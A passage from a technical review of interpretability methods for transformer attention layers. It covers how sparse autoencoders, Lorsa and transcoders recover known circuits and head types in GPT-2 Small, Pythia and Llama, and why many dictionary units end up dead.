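Makelov and colleagues also describe two ways in which SAEs failed to recover the task's variables. One is occlusion, in which an SAE learns units for one variable but misses another that is slightly weaker. This happened with the query of name mover 10.0 at the final token, which carries both the indirect object and subject names. Removing either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so the model uses both. Of the 216 names in the data, the SAEs found units for nearly all as indirect objects but for at most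 22 as subjects. This held for dictionaries of up to 8,192 units and L1 penalties that varied a hundredfold.

The supervised features for indirect objects are slightly longer vectors than those for subjects. To test whether this matters, the researchers subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect object's feature from each query and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more subject names the SAEs found.

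A toy model with random vectors of two different lengths reproduced the effect, but only at strict F1 thresholds such as 0.9. In the real head, the effect appeared at a threshold of 0.5, so something other than length may contribute. In circuit tracing, a missing unit is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the variable.

Over-splitting is the opposite problem. The order of the names has only two values, but SAEs trained on the same queries often used ten or more units to represent it. Each unit was active on a small set of prompts with the same name order. These sets overlapped little and had no apparent meaning. SAEs trained with different random starts and training sets had units that were more similar than chance would predict, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the splitting.

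The training objective can favour such splitting even with unlimited data. Makelov and colleagues generated points in 100 dimensions from two round clusters, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with $\lVert \mu \rVert = 2$. At every penalty strength they tried, a dictionary of 1,000 units pointing towards randomly chosen samples had a lower total loss than the seemingly ideal dictionary with one unit per cluster. The random scatter within a cluster has an expected squared length of 100, compared with 4 for the centre, so a dictionary can reduce its error much further by fitting scatter than by representing the clusters. Real activations also contain variation unrelated to the variable of interest, although perhaps less.

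Over-splitting may not be a mistake, since the model may not represent the order of the names as a single binary variable. But if an SAE splits the order across ten units, a researcher who deletes only one of them will underestimate how much the order matters.

### The limits of a known answer

The reference circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested it by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit were complete. The effects were roughly equal for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original value. Such gaps can stay hidden because some heads act as backups for others. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over.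 The study also left the MLP layers largely unexplained, although the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer. A dictionary unit that matches no known step may therefore be part of the mechanism that the study missed.

Supervised dictionaries inherit any error in the known account. All three templates that Makelov and colleagues used join the two names with "and", so their "order" variable is identical to the one Kissane and colleagues identified, and the supervised features would score perfectly under either description. Comparison with a supervised dictionary can show whether another dictionary contains the information, but not whether researchers have named it correctly. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of variables could describe the activations equally well.

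Researchers can also choose units to fit the explanation they expect. With hundreds of active units and many possible combinations of names, a broad search will find some impressive matches by chance. The researchers in the "and" study guarded against this better by selecting units by their effect on the output, interpreting them afterwards and then testing the interpretation without the SAE. Automated interpretation adds another risk because the circuit is now famous, so a language model that labels units for this task may repeat the published account instead of basing its labels on the evidence. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the main classes of heads from memory, though the model credits the work to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues.

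Finally, these results concern one task in one small model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a reconstruction that preserves such a simple behaviour may still fail on less regular text, while one that disrupts it has lost something important.

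### Newer methods and other answer keys

Later in 2024, Franco and Crovella traced the same circuit using singular vectors of the heads' own weights, with 256 prompts and no altered sentences. When they looked for the heads that influenced a later head's attention, they generally found those that Wang and colleagues had linked to it, along with others. Their method doesn't require training a dictionary, so a dictionary should offer more than these links, such as the distinction between positions before and after "and".

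Work from 2025 and 2026 also addresses other questions. In a two-layer model, He and colleagues combined Lorsa with MLP transcoders and recovered an induction circuit, a much simpler target than the indirect object circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to study the prompts that GPT-2 Small gets wrong. The model answered 79.7% of that study's prompts correctly, which leaves enough failures to compare with the successes.

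Researchers can avoid an incomplete reference by building a model whose features they know. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this with an MLP layer whose output is always a sum of a few of 8,192 known directions. SAEs with 8,192 units could in principle have represented these directions perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between the true directions and their closest matches was only 0.37 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect. Transcoders, which predict the layer's output from its input, did better on every measure in every configuration. An attention output SAE has the same limitation as the SAEs in this experiment because it receives only the layer's output. The experiment does not show whether multitoken transcoders or Lorsa would have a similar advantage in attention layers, because they also have to account for information moving between tokens.

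## Recovering induction, succession and arithmetic heads

The indirect object circuit tests a dictionary on only one task. A broader check is whether the dictionary contains units for the types of head that researchers had identified before they had dictionaries, as a good account of a layer should. The table compares attention output SAEs for GPT-2 Small with the Lorsa layers for Pythia-160M. "None reported" means that nobody described such a unit, though the dictionary may still contain one.

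| Head type | SAE units in GPT-2 Small | Lorsa units in Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Units from heads 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9 | Many, each for one word or kind of text |
| Previous token | All ten top units of head 4.11 | Units for particular tokens, such as "make" |
| Duplicate token | Nine of the top ten units of head 0.5, eight of head 3.0 | None reported |
| Successor | Units mainly from head 9.1 | One shown, in layer 6 |
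| Copy suppression | Units mainly from head 10.7 | One shown, in layer 8 |
| Name mover | Units mainly from heads 9.6 and 9.9 | Listed as found, but no example |
| Acronym | None reported | One shown, in layer 5, and several similar ones |
| Attention sink | None reported | Examples in layers 4, 7 and 10 |

For multitoken transcoders, the published results cover only induction features, which rely mainly on known induction heads.

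### Two induction heads that look redundant

Language models often have several induction heads, and it is unclear why they need more than one. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. When Kissane and colleagues compared the ten SAE units most strongly attributed to each, they noticed that the units of head 5.1 activated where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. For example, if a text contains "old red barn", a later "old red" matches two tokens before "barn", while a later "new red" matches only one. This suggested that head 5.1 requires the longer match, while one matching token is enough for head 5.5.

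The team then tested this without the dictionary, using the induction score, which is a head's average attention to the token that induction would predict next. They measured it on random token sequences with repeats of different lengths. They also found long matches in ordinary text and replaced one token so that only the last token before the prediction still matched.

| Induction score | Head 5.1 | Head 5.5 |
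|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, one token matches | Below 0.3 | About 0.7 |
| Random tokens, two or more match | Above 0.7 | Above 0.7 |
| Ordinary text, long match cut to one token | Falls from 0.55 to 0.05 | Still 0.43 |

Two further checks supported this finding. Head 5.1's direct effect on the logit of the correct token rose sharply with longer matches, while head 5.5's stayed about the same. In a random sample of text, most cases where head 5.1 gave more than 0.3 of its attention to a token other than the first were long matches, while most of head 5.5's were single-token matches.

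This is some of the best evidence that attention output SAEs are useful, because the dictionary suggested a hypothesis that was not obvious from the attention patterns, and the tests of that hypothesis did not depend on the dictionary. However, the finding covers only two heads in one model. Kissane and colleagues note that earlier researchers found long-prefix matching in both of the induction heads they studied in a two-layer model, so heads do not always divide the work this way.

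Researchers can also check an individual induction unit for cases it misses. In a million tokens, the "board" unit in GELU-2L stayed off 68 times when a simple rule predicted "board" by induction. The researchers read all 68 cases and judged that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because induction more strongly supported another word.

### Induction for one word

Lorsa splits induction into separate heads according to what they predict. He and colleagues list 20 interpretable Lorsa heads for Pythia-160M, including heads for induction on last names, on abbreviations, on the ending "ve" and in Italian text. The induction head they describe most fully is the "you" head, which original heads 5.0 and 5.7 share almost equally.

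He and colleagues trained SAEs on the Lorsa layer's inputs and outputs to find out what this unit reads and writes. They compared the SAE directions with the unit's value and output vectors. For the QK circuit, they removed one SAE feature at a time from either the query or the keys and measured how much the attention pattern changed.

| Part of the unit | Most important features |
|---|---|
| Query | "Current token is X" |
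| Key | "Previous token is X" and "current token is you" |
| Value | "Current token is you" or "your" |
| Output | "Say you" |

Here X stands for words that often precede "you", such as "with", "thank" and "do". After "thank you … thank", the unit attends from the second "thank" to "you" and raises the logit of "you". This is the standard account of induction restricted to one word, and its parts are consistent with each other. The ranking of query and key features is less reliable than it looks. It uses the largest change in attention found in a million tokens, so a feature that matters greatly in one text can outrank one that matters moderately in thousands.

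The long-prefix result also suggests that the two heads could be doing different jobs despite the even split. If head 5.0 supplied "you" after short matches and head 5.7 after long ones, their average shares could still be equal. He and colleagues did not test for this.

### Searching by effect

Pythia-160M has about 70,000 Lorsa heads across its 12 layers, so He and colleagues searched for heads by their effect on known behaviours. They chose prompts that call for a behaviour, such as continuing a series, and used path patching to delete one head at a time. A head was a candidate if deleting it changed the answer substantially.

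They also used a faster estimate. If $\ell$ is the logit of the correct token, the score of Lorsa head $h$ at token $i$ is

$$\text{attr}_h = z_i^h\, w_o^h \cdot \nabla_x \ell ,$$

where the gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ describes how the logit responds to a small change in the layer's output. If a head has activation 2.3 and the logit rises by 0.5 for each unit added along the head's direction, the score is 1.15. One gradient calculation can score every head on a prompt, whereas path patching needs a separate run for each. The estimate assumes that the logit keeps responding at the same rate as the change grows, so it can be wrong for heads with large effects.

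The example successor head attends to the previous number and predicts the next one. The copy-suppression head attends to an earlier mention of the sentence's subject and lowers the probability of repeating it. The acronym head attends to an opening parenthesis and the text before it, and predicts the abbreviation.

Each of these Lorsa heads can do only a limited amount alone, because it writes only one direction. Suppose the successor head's direction raises the logit of "4" by 1.0 and that of "8" by 0.2 for each unit of activation. The head favours "4" over "8" at every activation strength, so it can help predict 4 after 3, but its direct effect can't also favour 8 after 7. An original successor head doesn't have this restriction, and can turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". The Lorsa successor head must therefore either be specific to certain numbers or write something general,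 such as "a number comes next", unless later layers can decode different numbers from different activation strengths. One of the 20 listed heads, labelled as promoting "Four" or "Five", seems to be specific to certain numbers.

Luger and colleagues extend their objection about copying to succession, since succession may also be easier to understand as one behaviour than as many units. To show that Lorsa has fully recovered a successor head, researchers would have to collect the units for all the numbers, days and letters the original head handles and check that together they reproduce its output.

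Attention sinks are a simpler case, in which a head attends to the marker that opens every text, usually when no other token matches. No tokens come before the marker, so the residual stream at its position is the same in every text. A Lorsa head that attends only to the marker therefore always reads the same value, and its activation depends only on how much attention the marker gets. This activation measures how weakly the head's QK circuit matches other tokens. Separating these units from those that carry information about the text is useful, but they are also easy to recover because the attended token never changes.

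### Whether "cleaner" is a measurement

He and colleagues write that Lorsa finds "cleaner and finer-grained versions" of known heads. The versions are finer-grained by design, because thousands of units with one output direction each must divide the layer's computation more finely than 12 original heads. "Cleaner" is a judgement by eye. The automated interpretability scores compare Lorsa heads with SAE units, not with the original heads that Lorsa is supposed to improve on, and the preprint has no separate measure of cleanliness. It also gives no score for its claim that Lorsa is better than SAEs at finding circuits.

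Kissane and colleagues wrote a simple rule for when the "board" unit should be active, then counted how often it was active when it should not have been and inactive when it should have been. A similar rule would not be hard to design, and applying it to an original induction head and its Lorsa counterparts would show whether the Lorsa heads make fewer errors.

Finding these heads still counts in Lorsa's favour, because it shows that the dictionary has no obvious gaps, as it would if it lacked induction or succession. It is much weaker evidence that the other units are real. Searching some 70,000 units for those with the largest effect on number sequences will find units that affect number sequences, but it won't show what else they do. Luger et al. found that the original heads rarely behave on ordinary text as a narrow task suggests. He et al. did examine each unit's 16 strongest activations,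 drawn from 100 million, but a second behaviour at moderate strength would not appear among them.

A false unit, one that corresponds to nothing in the model, is even less likely to be found, because nobody searches for a behaviour that doesn't exist. Kissane et al. came closer to a fair test when they checked induction units in GELU-2L, because they included a control group. He et al. report no comparable control for the heads they rediscovered.

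### How three units identify 36

In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues studied prompts made of two numbers, an operator and an equals sign. They recorded each Lorsa head's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted it on a 100-by-100 grid. A head that responds only to the first number produces parallel stripes, and a head that responds to that number's last digit produces stripes spaced ten apart.

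For the prompt "36+62=", six heads carry information about the operands to the equals sign, three for each number. The three for 36 are in layer 16, and the three for 62 are in layer 15. No head identifies its number alone, but the conditions they respond to overlap.

| Operand | Condition for the head to be active | Numbers that satisfy all conditions so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | Between 27 and 43 | 17 numbers |
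| First | Last digit is 4, 5 or 6 | 34, 35, 36 |
| First | Last digit is 6, 7 or 8 | 36 |
| Second | Between 55 and 99 | 45 numbers |
| Second | Between 38 and 63 | 55 to 63 |
| Second | Last digit is 2 | 62 |

Only the last digit 6 meets both last-digit conditions for the first operand, and 36 is the only number between 27 and 43 that ends in 6. Similar conditions identify the second operand. Two ranges overlap in nine numbers, and another condition gives the exact last digit.

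This prompt is a favourable case. If the first number were 38, the same range would not be enough even if another head gave the last digit exactly, because 28 also lies between 27 and 43. The model would need a different combination of heads, and one example does not show that it has a suitable one for every number. The table also treats each head as either on or off, but activations vary in strength. In ordinary text, the head for last digits 4, 5 and 6 seemed to respond to numbers ending in 4 or 6, according to He and colleagues.

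The heads bring the operands together at the equals sign, but later components must add them to produce 98. The preprint reports no test in which changing one of these heads changes the answer as predicted.

The operands a head responds to can depend on the operator. The head that detects a second operand ending in 2 in "36+62=" responds to 2 or 12 for multiplication, and only to 2 for division. For subtraction, it responds when the smaller operand ends in 2. Another head, not among the six, responds when the second operand is 3, 6, 30 or 60 for multiplication, but its response has no clear relation to the operands for addition or subtraction.

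He and colleagues call these heads arithmetic-specific, but the ordinary text that activates them most strongly is more varied. For a head that responds to numbers ending in 4, one such text describes a football team's 4-4-2 formation, where the hyphens may look like minus signs. Another head, for numbers around 62, was highly active on a report that a boxer had landed 202 of 622 punches, followed by the percentage. Calculating that percentage requires division, though the text has no operator or equals sign.

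SAE units showed similar conditions on the operands, and other researchers had already found that individual MLP neurons handle arithmetic with a mixture of unrelated rules of thumb. This makes it less likely that the conditions are an artifact of Lorsa. The SAE evidence is limited, however, because both methods are used to find a sparse set of directions in the same layers and could share a bias towards fragmentary rules like these.

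### Units with no known counterpart

The conference version of the paper adds a type of head that nobody had reported in the original models. He and colleagues call it a subtoken induction head because it works with characters instead of whole tokens. Suppose "Marion" appears early in a text as a single token, and a later mention begins with the token "M". Ordinary induction finds no match because the earlier text contains no separate "M". In an example of this kind from He and colleagues, the head still predicts "arion".

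To do so, the head would have to match "M" with a token that starts with M and then write the rest of that token. Unlike ordinary induction, this wouldn't require a previous-token head, because the match and the continuation are inside the same token. Language models do have information about spelling, and induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku can match line endings that only sound alike, so the mechanism is plausible. A simpler explanation is that the head promotes all fragments of a name that has already appeared. Changing the later "M" to "S" would distinguish the two, because only the simpler head would still promote "arion".

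In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues also noticed heads that seem to attend to a text's topic words from every later token. They show one for the presidency and mention others for alcohol addiction, medication instructions and terms of service. They suggest that these "thematic anchors" keep the topic available, making the model more likely to predict words that fit it, but they call this an intuition and did not test it.

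The evidence for selective attention is the head's z pattern, which is large at words related to the presidency. As with the "Potter" head, the pattern could look similar if the head attended evenly to the whole text and its value vector picked out the topic words. Plotting the attention weights separately would distinguish the two cases. The unit, which resembles the one for texts about pets in GELU-2L, could be real in either case.

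### The missing links between layers

Induction depends on composition, in which one head writes information that a head in a later layer uses to decide where to attend. The "you" unit's keys contain "previous token is X" features, so something in an earlier layer must have written them. The list of 20 Lorsa heads includes a layer 4 unit for "previous token is can or could", which is a plausible source of such features. Yet He and colleagues report that their early attempts to find Lorsa heads that compose through queries or keys failed.

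The Lorsa paper does not describe the attempts to find links between previous-token units and induction units. Its path patching could not have found them, because it blocks every effect that passes through another attention head. A previous-token unit affects the answer mainly by changing where an induction unit attends, so it would score close to zero however important it was. Splitting heads into smaller units also makes the links harder to see in the weights. Where one original previous-token head feeds one induction head, Lorsa may have hundreds of small units in place of each, and the MLP layers between them can alter what the previous-token units wrote.

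Lorsa units may still be able to represent composition despite this failure. In a two-layer model with both attention and MLP layers replaced, He and colleagues traced induction from one layer to the next. They multiplied features through the QK circuit to find the pairs that contributed most to the attention score, and confirmed the links by removing features. That model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour, and none of the circuits they found in it involved the MLP features. For larger models, OpenMOSS introduced complete replacement models in February 2026. These combine Lorsa layers with transcoders so that researchers can trace such links on individual prompts.

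## Dead units and the low dimension of attention outputs

Most units in the 2025 Lorsa layers were dead, and He and colleagues had the same problem with attention output SAEs. Searching over training settings did not fix this, although SAEs of the same size on MLP outputs or the residual stream had few dead units when well configured. Dead units use memory and computation but explain nothing, so a dictionary full of them has far fewer useful units than its size suggests.

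Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues had already reported this problem in *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024). The share of dead units ranged from 5% in layer 4 to 84% in layer 11, where only about 4,000 of 24,576 units were live. Some of the units counted as dead may just be rarely active. Kissane and colleagues count a unit as dead if it never activates on 100,000 inputs, and a unit that activates once in a million tokens would be counted as dead about 90% of the time.

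In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) wrote that dead units were rarely an issue in their dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, but they plotted activation frequencies for only three dictionaries, all for the residual stream. Wang and colleagues later counted the dead units across the collection for *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (first posted in 2025, presented at ICML 2026). They found many dead units only in the dictionaries for attention outputs, in every layer, and in those for the last two MLP layers.

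Wang and colleagues also trained their own TopK SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B and counted a unit as dead if it stayed off for 10 million tokens. The table shows results for layer 15 with 64 active units per token.

| Units in dictionary | Dead, residual stream | Dead, attention output | Live, attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2% | 42% | 9,560 |
| 32,768 | 8% | 55% | 14,850 |
| 65,536 | 19% | 67% | 21,350 |

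Quadrupling the attention dictionary little more than doubled its live units.

### Measuring the effective dimension

Wang and colleagues suspected that attention outputs occupy only part of the residual stream's dimensions. To measure this, they collected 10 million activation vectors, subtracted the mean and computed the singular values $\sigma_k$, which show how much the data vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective dimension is

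$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 2, and values of 4, 4, 1 and 1 give 3.3, because the weak directions count for less.

The effective dimension of attention outputs was typically about 60% of the full space, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and residual streams. The table gives further results for middle layers, converted to percentages of the full space.

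| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |

Attention outputs always had a lower effective dimension than MLP outputs, but in the last two rows the residual stream's effective dimension was even lower. The contrast between attention outputs and the residual stream is therefore less universal than Wang and colleagues suggest.

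Removing the weaker directions from an attention output has little effect on the model's loss. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the strongest 39% of directions in the attention output recovered over 99% of the loss. Recovering as much for MLP outputs and the residual stream required keeping more than 95% of their directions.

### Overlap between heads

Each of the 32 heads in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B can write to at most 128 dimensions. Together they can fill all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream only if no two heads share a dimension. In a smaller example, if two heads each write to a plane in a four-dimensional space and the planes intersect in a line, the heads' combined output covers only three dimensions.

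In their February 2026 preprint, Wang and colleagues call this overlap an intuitive explanation, while their conference abstract presents it as the cause. Their direct evidence concerns the output matrix $W_O$. The variance of the attention output along a direction $e$ of length 1 splits into two factors:

$$\text{Var}(e \cdot W_O z) = \lVert v \rVert^2 \; \text{Var}(\hat v \cdot z), \qquad v = W_O^\top e, \quad \hat v = v / \lVert v \rVert .$$

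The first factor measures how much $W_O$ stretches or shrinks the direction, and the second measures how much the concatenated head outputs $z$ vary along it. Differences in variance among the strongest directions came mostly from the head outputs, while the drop in variance among the weakest came mainly from $W_O$ shrinking them.

Overlap between the heads' output subspaces cannot explain every case of dead units. The GPT-2 Small dictionaries had up to 84% dead units, but they were trained on $z$, where each head has its own coordinates and the subspaces therefore do not overlap. Overlap also does not establish attention superposition, since two heads can write in the same directions while performing different functions, as they did in the Othello model.

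### How a badly placed unit stays dead

Suppose activations have three coordinates but always lie on a circle of radius 1 in the plane where the third coordinate is zero. A TopK dictionary with $K = 1$ has four units in the plane, pointing along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0). A fifth unit starts at (0.20, 0.20, 0.96), which points mostly out of the plane.

| Activation | Unit (1, 0, 0) | Unit (0, 1, 0) | Fifth unit | Fifth unit, moved into the plane |
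|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Anywhere on the circle, one of the first four units scores at least 0.71, and the fifth never scores above 0.28. The fifth unit is therefore never selected, so it receives no gradient and its direction does not change. If it starts at the nearest direction in the plane, (0.71, 0.71, 0), it scores highest for activations around that direction, so it is selected and begins to learn.

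This example exaggerates the handicap. Nearly every random direction in 4,096 dimensions has about 60% of its squared length inside any given subspace of 2,500 dimensions. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) examines units that are dead before training begins, mainly in dictionaries for residual streams. After the mean was subtracted, low dimension caused many such deaths only where the effective dimension was below about 2% of the full space. The paper's measure of effective dimension uses variances instead of singular values, which gives lower numbers (2.5 instead of 3.3 for singular values of 4, 4, 1 and 1), but a layer at 60% would probably still be far above 2%. If low dimension kills units in attention dictionaries, many of those deaths must therefore occur during training.

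Wang and colleagues say that the causal mechanism is unresolved, and their data show that effective dimension is not the only factor in how many units are dead. The residual streams of layers 7, 15 and 23 in Llama-3.1-8B have almost the same effective dimension, between 3,611 and 3,664. Yet the dictionaries for these layers, with 32,768 units and 32 active per token, had 7%, 46% and 0.3% dead units respectively.

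Simon and colleagues attribute many deaths to a large average activation $\mu$. A unit with encoder direction $w$ receives

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu).$$

If the constant first term is large and negative, no text can activate the unit. If it is moderately positive, other units that point more directly along $\mu$ can still keep the unit from activating. The share of dead units at the start rose with the ratio of the mean's length to the length of the vector of standard deviations, and subtracting the mean from the data eliminated these dead units. The effect was small for the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia, where the ratio is low, and severe for several protein models. Testing this remedy on attention outputs would show how much of their dead-unit problem comes from the mean.

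### Starting inside the occupied subspace

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Active Subspace Initialization, changes only where the units start:

1. Subtract the mean from a batch of attention outputs and compute the singular vectors.
2. Keep the $d_{\text{init}}$ strongest directions as the columns of a matrix $V$. The main experiments used 768 of 4,096, and anything from 256 to 2,048 worked well.
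3. Draw random decoder directions and project each one onto the subspace, replacing $d_k$ with $VV^\top d_k$.
4. Set each unit's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction, and set the biases to zero.
5. Train as usual.

The abstract describes this as subspace-constrained training, but nothing keeps the units in the subspace after the first step. As a control, Wang and colleagues started the units in a random subspace of the same dimension, which made the dictionaries worse.

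The next table compares a standard TopK SAE, the same SAE with an auxiliary loss for dead units, and one with the new initialization. All three have 32,768 units, and the error is the normalized squared error.

| Model and layer | Dead: standard | Dead: auxiliary loss | Dead: new start | Error: standard | Error: auxiliary loss | Error: new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7 | 79% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.329 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
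| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 49% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 47% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.201 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 8 | 58% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.312 | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 50% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.301 | 0.281 | 0.281 |

In this comparison, 49% of the units in the standard SAE for layer 15 were dead, with 50 active per token. In the comparison by dictionary size, which allowed 64 active units per token, 55% were dead. Allowing more active units should reduce the share of dead ones, so that share evidently depends on other training details too.

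For dictionaries from 16,000 to one million units, the new initialization gave lower error than either alternative, but at the largest sizes it left more dead units than the auxiliary loss did. The paper's headline result, cutting dead units from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of one million, also required a different optimizer, SparseAdam. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of past gradients for every unit, even while the unit is inactive. When the unit activates, the outdated average can cause an update so large that the unit switches off again. SparseAdam updates a unit's average only when the unit receives a gradient.

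### The same remedy for Lorsa

Wang and colleagues adapted the method to Lorsa by dividing the Lorsa heads into groups, one for each original head. Each group copies the query and key weights of its original head. The value vectors start in the main directions that the original head reads, and each output vector is its value vector passed through that head's OV circuit. In a Lorsa with 32,768 heads for layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, this sharply reduced the number of dead heads and gave lower error than the auxiliary loss. Because the query and key weights changed as well, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the subspace.

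Each Lorsa head now starts as a fragment of one original head. If it still draws mostly on that head after training, its initialization may be part of the reason. Anyone using such a layer to estimate how many attention units are spread over several heads would need to account for this possibility.

### Other remedies

Many units in the GPT-2 Small dictionaries were dead even though Kissane and colleagues periodically reset rarely active ones, a method called resampling. After each reset, they cut the learning rate to a tenth and raised it again over the next 1,000 steps.

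The auxiliary loss from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives dead units something to learn. If $e$ is the error left by the live units and $\hat e$ is an attempt to reconstruct it with typically 512 dead units, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2,$$

usually with $\alpha = 1/32$. This adds about 10% to the computation. The method is still in use, for example in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which adapts it to transcoders that span several layers. It is less reliable when very few units may be active. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on artificial data, dead units increased at 15 active units per token despite the auxiliary loss. Many of them did activate occasionally, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.

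Simon and colleagues point out that the auxiliary loss cannot help a unit whose encoder value is negative on every input, because the ReLU blocks its gradient. For multitoken transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues used a penalty on negative encoder values, which addresses this case. It is hard to judge how well the penalty works on attention outputs, because Wang and colleagues did not test it on its own.

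Some training schedules cancel the benefit of the new initialization. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues began with thousands of active units per token and reduced this to 50 over the first tenth of training, because some units otherwise stayed off until halfway through training. Wang and colleagues found that their method failed when combined with this kind of schedule. In similar experiments with JumpReLU SAEs, they observed that the units drift out of the subspace while many are active. For such schedules, they recommend training first on data reduced to its main directions, then returning to the full space once few units are active.

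### Whether revived units are worth having

In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the new initialization roughly doubled the number of live units but reduced the reconstruction error by only 5% and the damage to the model's predictions by about 6%. The auxiliary loss revived nearly as many units but brought a smaller improvement, and across dictionary sizes it needed the most live units to reach a given error. A low share of dead units is therefore a poor measure of quality on its own.

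Wang and colleagues rated the interpretability of randomly chosen live units without knowing which dictionary they came from. They found a clear pattern, with at most two exceptions, in 31 of 50 units from the dictionary with the new initialization and 30 of 50 from the one with the standard initialization. Eight units in each sample had no pattern.

These ratings rule out a severe drop in quality but give little information about the extra units, which the raters did not examine separately. If half the live units are extra and the rest are as clear as those in the standard dictionary, anywhere from about 40% to 90% of the extra units could be clear, given the margin of error for 50 units.

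Simon and colleagues had a better test, because they could check units from a protein model against known biological properties. After they subtracted the mean, a dictionary of 2,048 units matched 100 of 187 properties, while a standard dictionary with four times as many units matched 73. So preventing dead units can yield meaningful ones, at least in that model.

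## What sparse reconstructions leave out

A dictionary with no dead units can still miss part of what its attention layer does. Some of what it misses remains in the reconstruction error. Other structure is lost even when the error is low, because the dictionary splits one operation among many units or between layers.

### Errors that two methods share

He et al. measured the fraction of variance that Lorsa and attention output SAEs left unexplained in every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. The fraction followed a similar trend across layers for both methods but was generally higher for Lorsa.

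In layers 2, 6 and 10 of Pythia-160M, tokens with a long error vector under one of the two methods tended to have a long one under the other. Across about 10,000 tokens, the two error vectors also pointed in related directions. This is unlikely to be chance, since two unrelated vectors with 768 entries typically have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.04.

Random variation in training would not make the errors of two such different methods agree. Some of the agreement may still arise because both methods tend to make large errors when the attention output has a large norm. Both also keep the strongest components of the output and drop the weakest, so they will often drop the same ones.

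He and colleagues suspect a more basic mismatch between sparse sums and how the model stores information. They suggest that the shared error may contain extremely rare features, which seldom appear in the dictionary's training data. It may also contain nonlinear components, or dense components that vary at almost every token and so do not fit a sum of a few active units. A larger dictionary might capture the rare features, but probably not the dense or nonlinear components.

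### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a way to divide the error. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts an autoencoder's error from the original activation:

$$x - \hat x = Bx + r .$$

The first term is the linear error and the remainder $r$ is the nonlinear error. (The regression also includes a constant.)

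A feature missing from the dictionary produces error that is a linear function of the activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one per feature, and the dictionary has a unit only for the first. It reconstructs $(3, 1)$ as $(3, 0)$, and the error is $(0, 1)$. Multiplying the activation by a matrix that keeps the second coordinate and deletes the first gives the error on every text.

A unit with a threshold produces nonlinear error. If it sets activations below 1 to zero, then true activations of 0, 0.5 and 3 leave errors of 0, 0.5 and 0. The best straight-line fit of error against true activation explains only 13% of the variation in the error.

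Engels and colleagues applied the method to autoencoders trained on the residual streams of two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using only tokens after the 200th position. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the layer, dictionary size and L0. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained in most cases. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly, so the difficulty seems to depend largely on the text. This makes the token-by-token agreement between Lorsa and SAEs less surprising.

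In middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about constant as the dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, so all the improvement came from a reduction in linear error. The fitted curves also suggest that some linear error would remain however large the dictionary. A dense component confined to a few dimensions would behave this way, since a matrix can predict it but additional sparse units capture little of it. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew.

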